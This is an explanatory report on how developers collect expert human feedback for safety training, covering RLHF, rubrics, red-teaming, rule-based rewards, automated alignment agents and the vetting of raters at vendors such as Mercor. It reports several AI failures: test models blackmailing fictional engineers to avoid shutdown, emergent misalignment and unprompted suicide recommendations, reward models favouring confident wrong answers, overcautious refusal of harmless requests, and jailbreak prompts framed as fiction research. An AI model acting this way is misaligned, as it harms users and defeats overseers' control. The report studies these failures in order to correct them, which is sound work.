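# Scaling up expert human feedback for AI safety training

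## What human feedback does in training a model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to write example answers, judge the models' answers and try to make the models misbehave. The industry calls these people annotators, labellers or raters, and calls their work human feedback. Developers use this feedback to shape how a model behaves after it has picked up most of its knowledge from ordinary text. Some raters need no particular background. Others are domain experts, such as psychiatrists, lawyers and virologists, whom developers hire because a layperson often can't tell a sound answer from one that is merely fluent. Many of them come through data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit and manage raters and sell their work to AI developers.

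Part of this work concerns safety, meaning answers that could hurt the user or someone else. A person in distress might tell a chatbot that they see no way forward and ask what to do. The chatbot could fail them by brushing the message off, agreeing that things are hopeless, supplying dangerous detail or refusing to talk. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study of psychiatrists grading chatbot answers, that users can experience a generic disclaimer as invalidating, and that in a crisis a refusal may keep them from resources they urgently need. So training the model to refuse doesn't solve the problem. Somebody has to know what a good answer looks like, and training has to teach that to the model.

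### Examples to imitate

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, on a vast amount of text, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. That is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) noted. This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Given the distressed message, a model with only this training might continue with whatever the next poster on an internet forum would have typed.

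The first remedy is a demonstration, an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A rater reads the distressed message and writes the reply the chatbot should have given, which might ask whether the user is in immediate danger, name a crisis service and encourage them to contact someone they trust. In a stage called supervised fine-tuning, the developer then continues training the model on such pairs of message and reply, adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the written reply more probable. OpenAI's demonstration set for InstructGPT covered about 13,000 prompts, which are the messages users type in.

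### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging answers is quicker than writing good ones, and most people can recognise a better answer more easily than they can produce one. Developers therefore also collect preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), includes two answers to a user who says they are depressed and asks what to do. LaMDA, a Google model, suggested a stand-up show on Netflix or YouTube to make the user laugh and forget about it. Anthropic's model urged professional help and, in the meantime, sleep, exercise and the company of supportive friends. Nearly any rater would pick the second answer, but a psychiatrist might still mark it down because it never asks whether the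 user is safe and ends by telling them "I truly care about you". A rater who only picks the better answer does not record these problems.

From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Call the scores of answers A and B *a* and *b*. The reward model's prediction of what a rater will choose is a logistic function of the difference between them:

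P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the answer that recommends professional help scores 1.5 and the comedy answer scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when the gap is 3. Training adjusts the scores to better match the raters' choices. If a rater picks the first answer, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater picks the comedy answer, the penalty is 1.31, and the algorithm corrects the scores more strongly. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and set it so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged a score of 0.

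Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time to collect more data from each sitting. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, although comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily and provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The chatbot answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels. A small group of people can influence this much training because the reward model scores answers for them on prompts they never saw. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers now use direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that trains the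 chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Leverage also magnifies mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's probabilities matched raters' choices well on helpfulness data, but that the match broke down as reinforcement learning pushed toward much higher scores. They also gave the reward model two replies to a question about American presidential elections, and it strongly preferred a long, confident reply that put the winning threshold at 250 electoral votes, when it is 270, to one that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written that example by hand, so it differed from anything in the reward model's training data and can't be used to estimate an error rate. Still, a warm, polished reply to a suicidal user that is clinically mistaken is the same kind of error, and raters who can't spot it will train the reward model to score such replies highly.

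### Rubrics, attacks and filters

A comparison records which answer a grader preferred but not why. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score one answer at a time. For the distressed user, it might give five points for asking about immediate danger, three for naming a crisis service that exists in the user's country and two for a plain, unhurried tone, and deduct ten for any detail about self-harm methods. An answer that asks about danger and names the service but sounds like a leaflet earns eight. The total can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the grader can be a person or another model.

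Experts matter most in writing the grading criteria. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford, says she draws on cases from her own practice, writes questions as a patient and as a doctor, and steps in where an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, then write the rubrics they grade with. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists used a shared rubric of eight factors to grade 360 answers by four models to invented mental-health messages.

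Raters can judge how a model responds to a dangerous message only if someone has written one, and ordinary traffic contains few. For each InstructGPT answer, OpenAI's raters recorded whether it encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm. Ouyang and colleagues reported that this and several other labels came up too rarely in answers to customers' prompts to show a significant difference between models. Developers therefore pay people to write red-team prompts, which are designed to make the model misbehave. A red-teamer might present a request for methods of self-harm as research for a novel, or play a user who grows more hopeless over twenty messages to see whether the chatbot goes along.

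Anthropic released 38,961 such attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The paper compared four types of model at three sizes and found that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference to the other types. This is decent evidence that the feedback had an effect, though the models were small by present standards.

How red-teamers record their choices also matters. Anthropic asked them to pick the more harmful of two answers at each turn, and the conversation then continued from that answer. Bai and colleagues later regretted this, because the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but were probably a poor guide to good behaviour. They advised others to steer conversations toward the less harmful answer instead. In the distressed-user case, a developer that copied the original design would have many examples of harmful replies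 to a suicidal person but few of the patient reply it wants.

Raters also label material for safety classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a user's message or a chatbot's answer is safe. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, learned from human labels. If a classifier flags the distressed message, the surrounding software can show a crisis line or hold back a harmful reply. A developer can retrain and replace the classifier without changing the main model, which matters when time is short. But raters need questions they can answer. OpenAI at first asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

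### From forty contractors to a market for specialists

The two projects that set this pattern in 2022 were small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. When these priorities conflicted in training, as they can when a desperate person asks for something dangerous, OpenAI left the hard decisions to later work. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, trained on demonstrations and on rankings for 33,000 prompts, to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

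Anthropic relied on a core of around 30 "select" workers, half from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus a larger group that worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming. Early on, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Anthropic looked for workers who wrote well and held interesting conversations, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It did not require clinical expertise, which was evidently unnecessary for everyday requests.

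Since then, both the people doing the work and the time each piece takes have changed. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese-language feature by 科技迷M (2026), offers one explanation. Chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were not dependable enough for real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, and the model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies set out to create one and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down in detail what makes a piece of work good.

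One of those professionals, a writer the feature calls Katya, joined several hundred people in a Mercor project. They wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and an exhaustive list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. In 2022, by contrast, a rater clicked on the better of two replies and continued the chat.

The recruits have changed accordingly. Mercor's openings range from astronomers and psychologists to investment bankers and poets, and a contractor may stay on one project for weeks or months, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The company's chief executive says its network has more than 100,000 people, Dagens PS reported in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for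 physicians, while the average AI trainer industry-wide earns about $31 an hour. Experts there typically write a clinical case or legal question hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answer.

Generalist work continues. Katya's next assignment was to grade conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising their English. Most of the expert work that reporters describe aims to make models competent in a profession, with safety as one criterion among others. Outsiders can't tell how much of it is safety work in the narrower sense, such as the distressed-user case.

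Developers publish little about how they collect human feedback. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines the public documentation of six model families from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba) using ten questions, including how each developer hired and prepared its raters, how much preference data it collected and whether it released any. It found detailed answers only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. For those models, developers reported using 30 to 40 raters and, in most cases, collecting between 50,000 and 200,000 comparisons, though Meta reported about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023. For recent models, the paper found nothing on the number of raters or their training, and the reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not make clear whether human comparisons were used at all. The only preference dataset released for any of the six families is Anthropic's,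 from 2022.

Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy, the obvious explanation, but he gives more weight to three others: developers now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly replace it with AI feedback, judgements that a model makes by applying written rules. His survey covers only documents, so a company could be doing careful expert work without publishing anything about it. The raters can't supply the missing information either. Katya's managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the data were for.

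Suppose a developer discovers after release that its chatbot tends to agree with users who feel hopeless once a conversation runs long. It would want psychiatrists to write demonstrations and a rubric, compare new answers, red-team the corrected model and label examples for a classifier. Retraining can be fast. In 2022, Anthropic retrained its reward model and chatbot about once a week for roughly five weeks, using 22,000 new comparisons in total, with its few dozen regular workers. But all of those comparisons were about helpfulness, and none came from red-teaming. It is therefore unclear whether the current process, with specialists who may spend hours on a single task, could produce new safety training data within days or weeks of someone finding a dangerous fault.

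## Choosing which safety data to ask people for, and how much

How fast a developer can correct a fault depends partly on what it asks experts to produce. Demonstrations, comparisons, rubrics, classifier labels and changes to the behaviour policy (the developer's written rules for the model) correct different faults, and some take far more expert hours than others.

### Matching the data to the fault

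A chatbot may drift into agreeing with users who feel hopeless when a conversation runs long. If it never produces a good reply at that point, it needs demonstrations, because comparing two bad replies teaches it only which is less bad. If each demonstration takes a psychiatrist half an hour, including reading the conversation so far, 500 would take 250 hours, or about six weeks' work for one psychiatrist and a little over three days for ten.

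Comparisons make more sense when the model already gives the right reply some of the time and the developer wants it to do so reliably. Each comparison takes minutes, but a reward model usually learns from thousands of them, and at five minutes each, 10,000 comparisons take more than 800 hours. With a rubric, a psychiatrist writes down at the start what a good reply contains, and a model can then grade as many replies as the developer likes, with the psychiatrist returning only to check the grades. Rubrics suit faults a grader can recognise from a description, such as failing to ask about immediate danger, but probably suit faults of tone and timing less well.

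Labels for training a classifier cost the least per item, since the expert often answers only yes or no. But a classifier can only block a harmful reply, not write a better one.

Sometimes the raters and graders followed the behaviour policy correctly, and the problem was the policy itself. A rule that the chatbot should be supportive, with no guidance on what to do when support turns into agreeing that life is hopeless, could produce this behaviour, and more data gathered under the same rule would strengthen it. Rewriting the rule takes only a few senior people and perhaps some days of argument, so it makes sense to check the policy before ordering anything else. The chatbot's behaviour won't change, though, until raters or a model apply the new rule.

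### How few examples have sufficed

The 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons that Chalkidis found behind early models were used to shape a whole assistant, and correcting one behaviour seems to take far less data. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations alone, and human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of test prompts. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with safety. The model answered safely on 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but on only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when that intent was unstated.

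In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred, about 3% of the set, made the models much safer. With more, the models began refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Such refusals can hurt the same users as unsafe answers do, for example when a chatbot shuts down at any mention of death.

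Classifiers can need even fewer human examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) took a single observed example of each strategy for jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards, had a language model write many variations on it, and fine-tuned a classifier on the results. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240th as often as before, and attacks that differed from the observed ones less than 1/15th as often. People contributed little beyond spotting the first example. But a model can write variations on a jailbreak because it can recognise one, and it may not be able to do the same for a subtle clinical misjudgement that it doesn't notice.

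Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, could make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI induced this effect in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code and then tried to undo it. Training on secure code repaired the model in 35 steps of four examples each, which comes to 140 examples, though the paper gives 120. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code, worked almost as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

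OpenAI warned that light fine-tuning may not cure other kinds of misbehaviour, and its paper includes a case where it didn't. A version of GPT-4o trained only to be helpful, which the company used for internal evaluations, gave unprompted suicide recommendations, and fine-tuning it on benign human-written data made this worse. The repaired model also still showed some misbehaviour on a wider set of tests after 180 steps.

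With so few examples, wrong ones have a large effect. In the same paper, OpenAI held the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was incorrect. The model showed mild misalignment only when insecure code made up three quarters of the set, but a quarter was enough when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice. Jafari and colleagues similarly argue that if about 1,000 examples labelled by experts can adapt a model to a specialist field, disagreement among those few experts has an outsized effect on the result.

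### Whether a narrow fix spreads

Nobody can write an example of every dangerous conversation, so it matters whether a fix for one behaviour carries over to related ones. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that it does. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples plus 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, after removing any that also touched on certain other categories. The models improved on categories left out of their fine-tuning data, and even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original on the general test. Models trained on a mixture of categories did better still, so it is worth collecting examples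 from several categories when there is time. The repair experiments in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) had similar results. Across three open models, most kinds of good data reduced misalignment to a low level, whatever kind of bad data had caused it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that differences in answer length can make safety data look more effective than it is. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter open model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. It recovered within 40 examples, even faster than in OpenAI's experiment, and resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared and, by their account, so did most of the rapid recovery. The model may have learned as much about answer length as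 about caution. The study trained only one model, mostly on one dataset, and GPT-4o may behave differently. Still, a psychiatrist's demonstrations will probably be longer than the replies they correct, and a developer who doesn't control for length may mistake its effect for the effect of the psychiatrist's advice.

Another limit is that safety data can fix a model's behaviour on standard tests but not on different ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misbehaviour on the standard test questions fell almost to zero. But when the instructions asked for answers laid out as Python code, which resembled the original bad data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from a model never trained on that data. A developer might accept that rate for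 many faults, though perhaps not for replies to suicidal users. Diluting the bad data worked less well than training on good data afterwards. A GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was one-fifth insecure code passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked for the Python layout. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reports second-hand that standard RLHF on a misaligned model fixed its behaviour in chat tests but not when it carried out tasks as an agent.

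The evidence closest to a developer's real problem comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to similar scenarios, prompting the assistant to reason openly about its values as well as refuse. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1%.

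A much smaller set of conversations, which looked nothing like the tests, matched this result. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The set held 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), against 85 million for the larger set of temptation scenarios, and the model trained on it also scored better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The assistant's answers mattered most. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

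Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on the failing cases when the problem is narrow, such as weakness to one jailbreak. The chatbot's agreement with hopeless users could be a narrow problem, or it could be one symptom of a general tendency to please. A developer would have to find out which before choosing the data, because training on thousands of near-copies of the failing conversation might improve the test score without removing the general tendency. If the problem is general, experts might do more good by writing replies that show their reasoning across a range of situations. This extrapolates from tests of AI agents under temptation to clinical conversations, where nobody has checked it.

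### When a model applies the rules

In that experiment, people supplied the principles and Claude wrote the training data. The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 Anthropic paper that replaced human labels of harmfulness with a short list of principles. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developer trains the reward model on those comparisons. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

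Del Pinal and colleagues used the first stage of this method. In their example, a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to rob a convenience store. The original model discusses foot traffic and security cameras, while the rewritten answer calls the plan illegal and unwise and declines to help. They also found that the choice of principles affected the result. Among models trained on the full range of safety categories, one whose principles came from virtue ethics was the safest, and one taught to subordinate itself to human authority was the least safe. Anthropic has since expanded its own list of principles into a long published document, *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that this document directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training.

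*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains why OpenAI stopped collecting new human safety data whenever its policy changed. Without very precise instructions, raters fell back on their own views, and models trained on their choices could become overcautious or judgemental. In one OpenAI experiment on self-harm requests, some raters preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Fixing such errors meant relabelling old data or buying new data, and this had to be repeated each time the policy or the way people used the model changed.

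The replacement splits the policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user, or gives forbidden detail. A grader model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of the estimates is added to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model during reinforcement learning. When the policy changes, the developer edits the statements and refits the weights. People labelled only about 500 answers, which OpenAI used to tune the grader's instructions. On a combined measure of avoiding both unsafe answers and needless refusals, the system scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that such rules may be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging essays. The same may be true of replies to grieving people.

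*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, teaches the policy to the model itself. The developer gives a model the relevant rules along with each prompt, the model reasons through the prompt and answers, and a second model that also has the rules discards poor attempts. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them. During a later round of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the rules scores new answers. People don't write any of the answers, but the developer still has to supply the rules.

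In these successes, somebody had put the rule into words, a grader could check compliance from the text alone, and the grading model was good enough. When these conditions fail, AI feedback adds little. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference comparisons, mostly from public sources, to train the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and measured how much each way of cleaning the data helped. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The models' labels improved by 0.9 points when the models were shown similar examples that people had already judged. This is a smaller gain than direct human work gives, but the method costs almost nothing to extend.

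The information and tools given to raters mattered as much. In a separate comparison that started from a score of 71.0, raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Those who also saw a model's notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain added 1.1. Raters who followed the full procedure, using search engines and AI assistants but making the final decision themselves, added 3.2. Unaided human judgement therefore did only slightly better than the language models had, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the judging models of the time were a weak point. They tested only the first of eight rounds, and more on general preferences than on specialist safety questions. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the starting model.

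### Ten failures and 28 researchers

By 2026 developers had begun to automate the choice of data as well. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that used fine-tuning, with little human help, to reduce faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and leaking private information, each in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

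For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. The agents shared their results with each other. The score combined three to five public benchmarks so that neglecting any one pulled the total towards zero. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved a benchmark the agents had not known about, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

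The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck. They also doubt that their volunteers represent the strongest researchers in the field. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Anthropic's summary of the study makes the gap look larger. Its chart for deception compares the agents' 85%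 of the possible improvement with 20% for the human ideas, but the 20% is an average over six people, and the agents' best method beat the best human one by about 20%.

The authors see the result as a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This is appealing because an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the repairs made all ten models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The check on general abilities missed this because it could detect only drops bigger than about 11 to 13 points.

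In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training data. Its best set contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, whereas open projects have used 300,000 comparisons or more. The corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some safety-relevant training, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples are enough on their own. Sonnet 5 had also been optimising for the same audit that produced the final score.

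### What is left for experts to do

If a few hundred or a few thousand good examples can correct a behaviour, and a model can write most of them, a developer may need experts more for their judgement than for the number of examples they can write. A dozen experienced clinicians might then do more for the chatbot than a thousand raters. A psychiatrist would define the right reply to a hopeless user in enough detail for a grader to apply, then check some of the grades. Even the automated study needed this kind of work, since its researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before admitting it. Experts would also look for cases that the policy's writers never imagined. This matters because, as Chen and colleagues concede, new or rare failures have no benchmark for their agents to optimise.

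Models are already starting to make some of those judgements. Chen and colleagues ran their agents 30 times from a human researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and starting from the human idea made no difference. *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among its authors. But proposing a training method is a different skill from knowing what a suicidal person needs to hear, and people still chose the benchmarks for Chen and colleagues' 60 runs.

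There is more evidence that developers will still need many people. A model used as a grader can have the same fault it is meant to catch. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to pick the best of their 10,000 transcripts, the result was worse than with a simple filter, which they attribute to the reward model's poor grasp of how to behave in such situations. Anthropic has also admitted, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for those behaviours.

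Finding the cases that a policy missed can also take a lot of work. If the chatbot goes wrong in one in a thousand long conversations, people would have to read about 100,000 of them to collect 100 instances for experts to study. A classifier could do most of the searching, but only after people had found and labelled enough instances to train it.

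## Finding and vetting domain experts

A developer that hires a dozen psychiatrists to define a good reply to a hopeless user has to know each of them and trust their judgement. If it hires several hundred people to read long conversations and flag the bad ones, it needs a cheap way to test, contract and instruct strangers. It can recruit through several channels in either case, and they differ mostly in who picks the people.

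### Who picks the people

Mercor, Handshake and micro1 run marketplaces for experts. A developer describes whom it wants, the marketplace finds and screens them, and the developer pays for their time. In *Mercor*, a company profile written for investors, Kim (2026) reports that Mercor's experts earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025. The profile also gives a figure from early 2024 that Mercor charged clients about 35% on top of experts' pay, which would bring the developer's cost to about $115 an hour. Kim also describes the 35% as Mercor's share of the final price, in which case the cost would be about $130. Mercor doesn't publish its prices.

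A marketplace suits a developer that has its own staff to write instructions and supervise the work. Which experts a marketplace can supply depends on the network it grew from. Handshake began as a college recruiting network with 18 million students and alumni, according to Contrary Research, so it can probably find doctoral students more easily than psychiatrists with ten years of practice.

Managed vendors such as Surge and Scale take on more of the work. Surge recruits through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, assigns the work, monitors the results and charges by the project. Contrary Research reports that Surge's prices range from 50% above competitors' to ten times as much. Scale recruits for language models through its Outlier platform and promises to match each project to "verified domain experts". Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI* advertises alumni of every Ivy League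 university and expertise in more than 370 fields, but a buyer learns nothing from this marketing about the people who will grade its suicide-risk conversations. A developer that uses a managed vendor should ask for the graders' qualifications, because otherwise it may see only the finished data.

Prolific, a British platform, began as a way for academics to find paid participants for surveys and experiments. Researchers filter participants by criteria such as age, country or a history of depression, and pay them through the site, which adds a fee. This works well for learning whether people who have been depressed find a reply dismissive, but less well for finding a psychiatrist, because much of the profile information is self-reported. Prolific also offers participants whose skills it has checked.

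A developer can also employ raters directly. This lets it choose and train each rater, but it has to pay their salaries even when there is little work. Direct employment therefore makes most sense for the few people who write the rules and for very sensitive work.

A developer can also recruit its own panel of experts instead of employing them or hiring them through a vendor. OpenAI's Global Physician Network is the best-known example. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 licensed physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years. That averages about 22 outputs a week per physician, which a practising doctor could fit around a clinic. The physicians judge whether answers are accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician, leads the network. According to OpenAI's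 *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026), its members help define what a good answer is as well as check facts.

OpenAI did something similar for the distressed-user problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes working with more than 170 mental health experts and claims a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. OpenAI measured this itself, and the result can't show how much of the gain came from choosing these experts rather than others. But such a panel lets the developer choose people by reputation and keep them as its policy changes, which is what the dozen psychiatrists call for. The developer also has to do the recruiting, contracting and scheduling that a vendor would otherwise do.

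### From advertisement to first task

Mercor's hiring process is the best documented, by both observers and applicants. It often starts with a job post that looks like a scam. Katya, the writer in the feature that 科技迷M posted, clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led to Mercor's site, which she closed when it asked her to turn on her camera. A few weeks later, Mercor invited her to apply and, still unemployed, she returned. Mercor pays $250 for a successful referral, which Mint says has contributed to a flood of such posts. Public referral links bring in many applicants, but a busy psychiatrist is more likely to respond to a message from a colleague.

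Applicants then have a video interview of about 20 minutes with an AI voice, which asks about their résumé and follows up on their answers. Katya's interviewer, "Melvin", seemed to have read her résumé. Kim reports that candidates can retake the interview up to three times. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, interviewers of this kind also count filler words and measure the pace of speech, and people with doctorates complain on Reddit that they can't pass and don't understand why. If pace and fluency affect the result, the interview could turn away good clinicians who speak slowly or whose first language isn't English.

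Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2% of applicants. Mint reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, which would take 1.5 to 3 million applicants at that rate. Mercor may have had that many, or it may count every application to every project. The rate depends as much on how many people apply as on how good the successful applicants are, and a company that pays for referrals and interviews by machine can raise the number of applicants cheaply.

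For some roles, candidates also complete a written exercise before the interview, using a rubric to judge AI answers. DataAnnotation relies more heavily on such exercises and requires applicants to pass tests that imitate the job. Mercor reuses a passed assessment for similar roles, so a physician who has passed a test of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to requalify for each project. That saves time, but passing a test of diagnosis is weak evidence that someone can judge a reply to a suicidal user.

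After selection, Mercor has outside firms verify the applicant's identity and run a background check. The developer should add a licence check for clinicians. Medical regulators in many countries publish searchable registers, but the developer also has to confirm that the person on the call is the one listed, since anyone can copy a real psychiatrist's name and licence number onto a résumé.

The contractor then signs terms of work and an agreement covering confidentiality and intellectual property. Laura Kittel, an academic, told the Wall Street Journal (in the article Mint carries) that she read her contract as giving away free rights to her past and future papers. When she tried to amend it, Melvin replied by email that she couldn't. Mercor says the terms cover only material that workers choose to use on a project. Kittel may have misread a badly worded clause, but a professor whose university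 owns part of her research can't sign without being sure what the contract covers. Developers that want senior people should offer a contract they can negotiate.

Confidentiality also makes vetting harder for the next employer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes "hefty non-disclosure agreements". 科技迷M quotes one that lets workers say only that they provided expertise in some field to a top AI lab. The best evidence that someone can judge model answers is that they have done it well before, but a rater who moves to another vendor can't show that work.

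Contractors must also install time-tracking software. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that the software confirms they are working during paid hours and helps catch those who use AI to do the grading. Chris, another contractor in the feature that 科技迷M posted, had to use Insightful, which recorded his time to the second and could dock his pay for minutes it classed as unproductive. He feared that managers would drop him for being slow, so he switched it off while he read instructions and worked unpaid when a task ran over. A developer that plans from the logged hours will therefore underestimate how long careful work takes.

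Work sometimes starts very quickly after that. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it emailed her another offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. If she signed the contract, her onboarding call would begin in 45 minutes. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake. She had already passed the interview and the checks, so her case shows how fast a vendor can restart someone it knows. The schedule left her no time to study a long behaviour policy.

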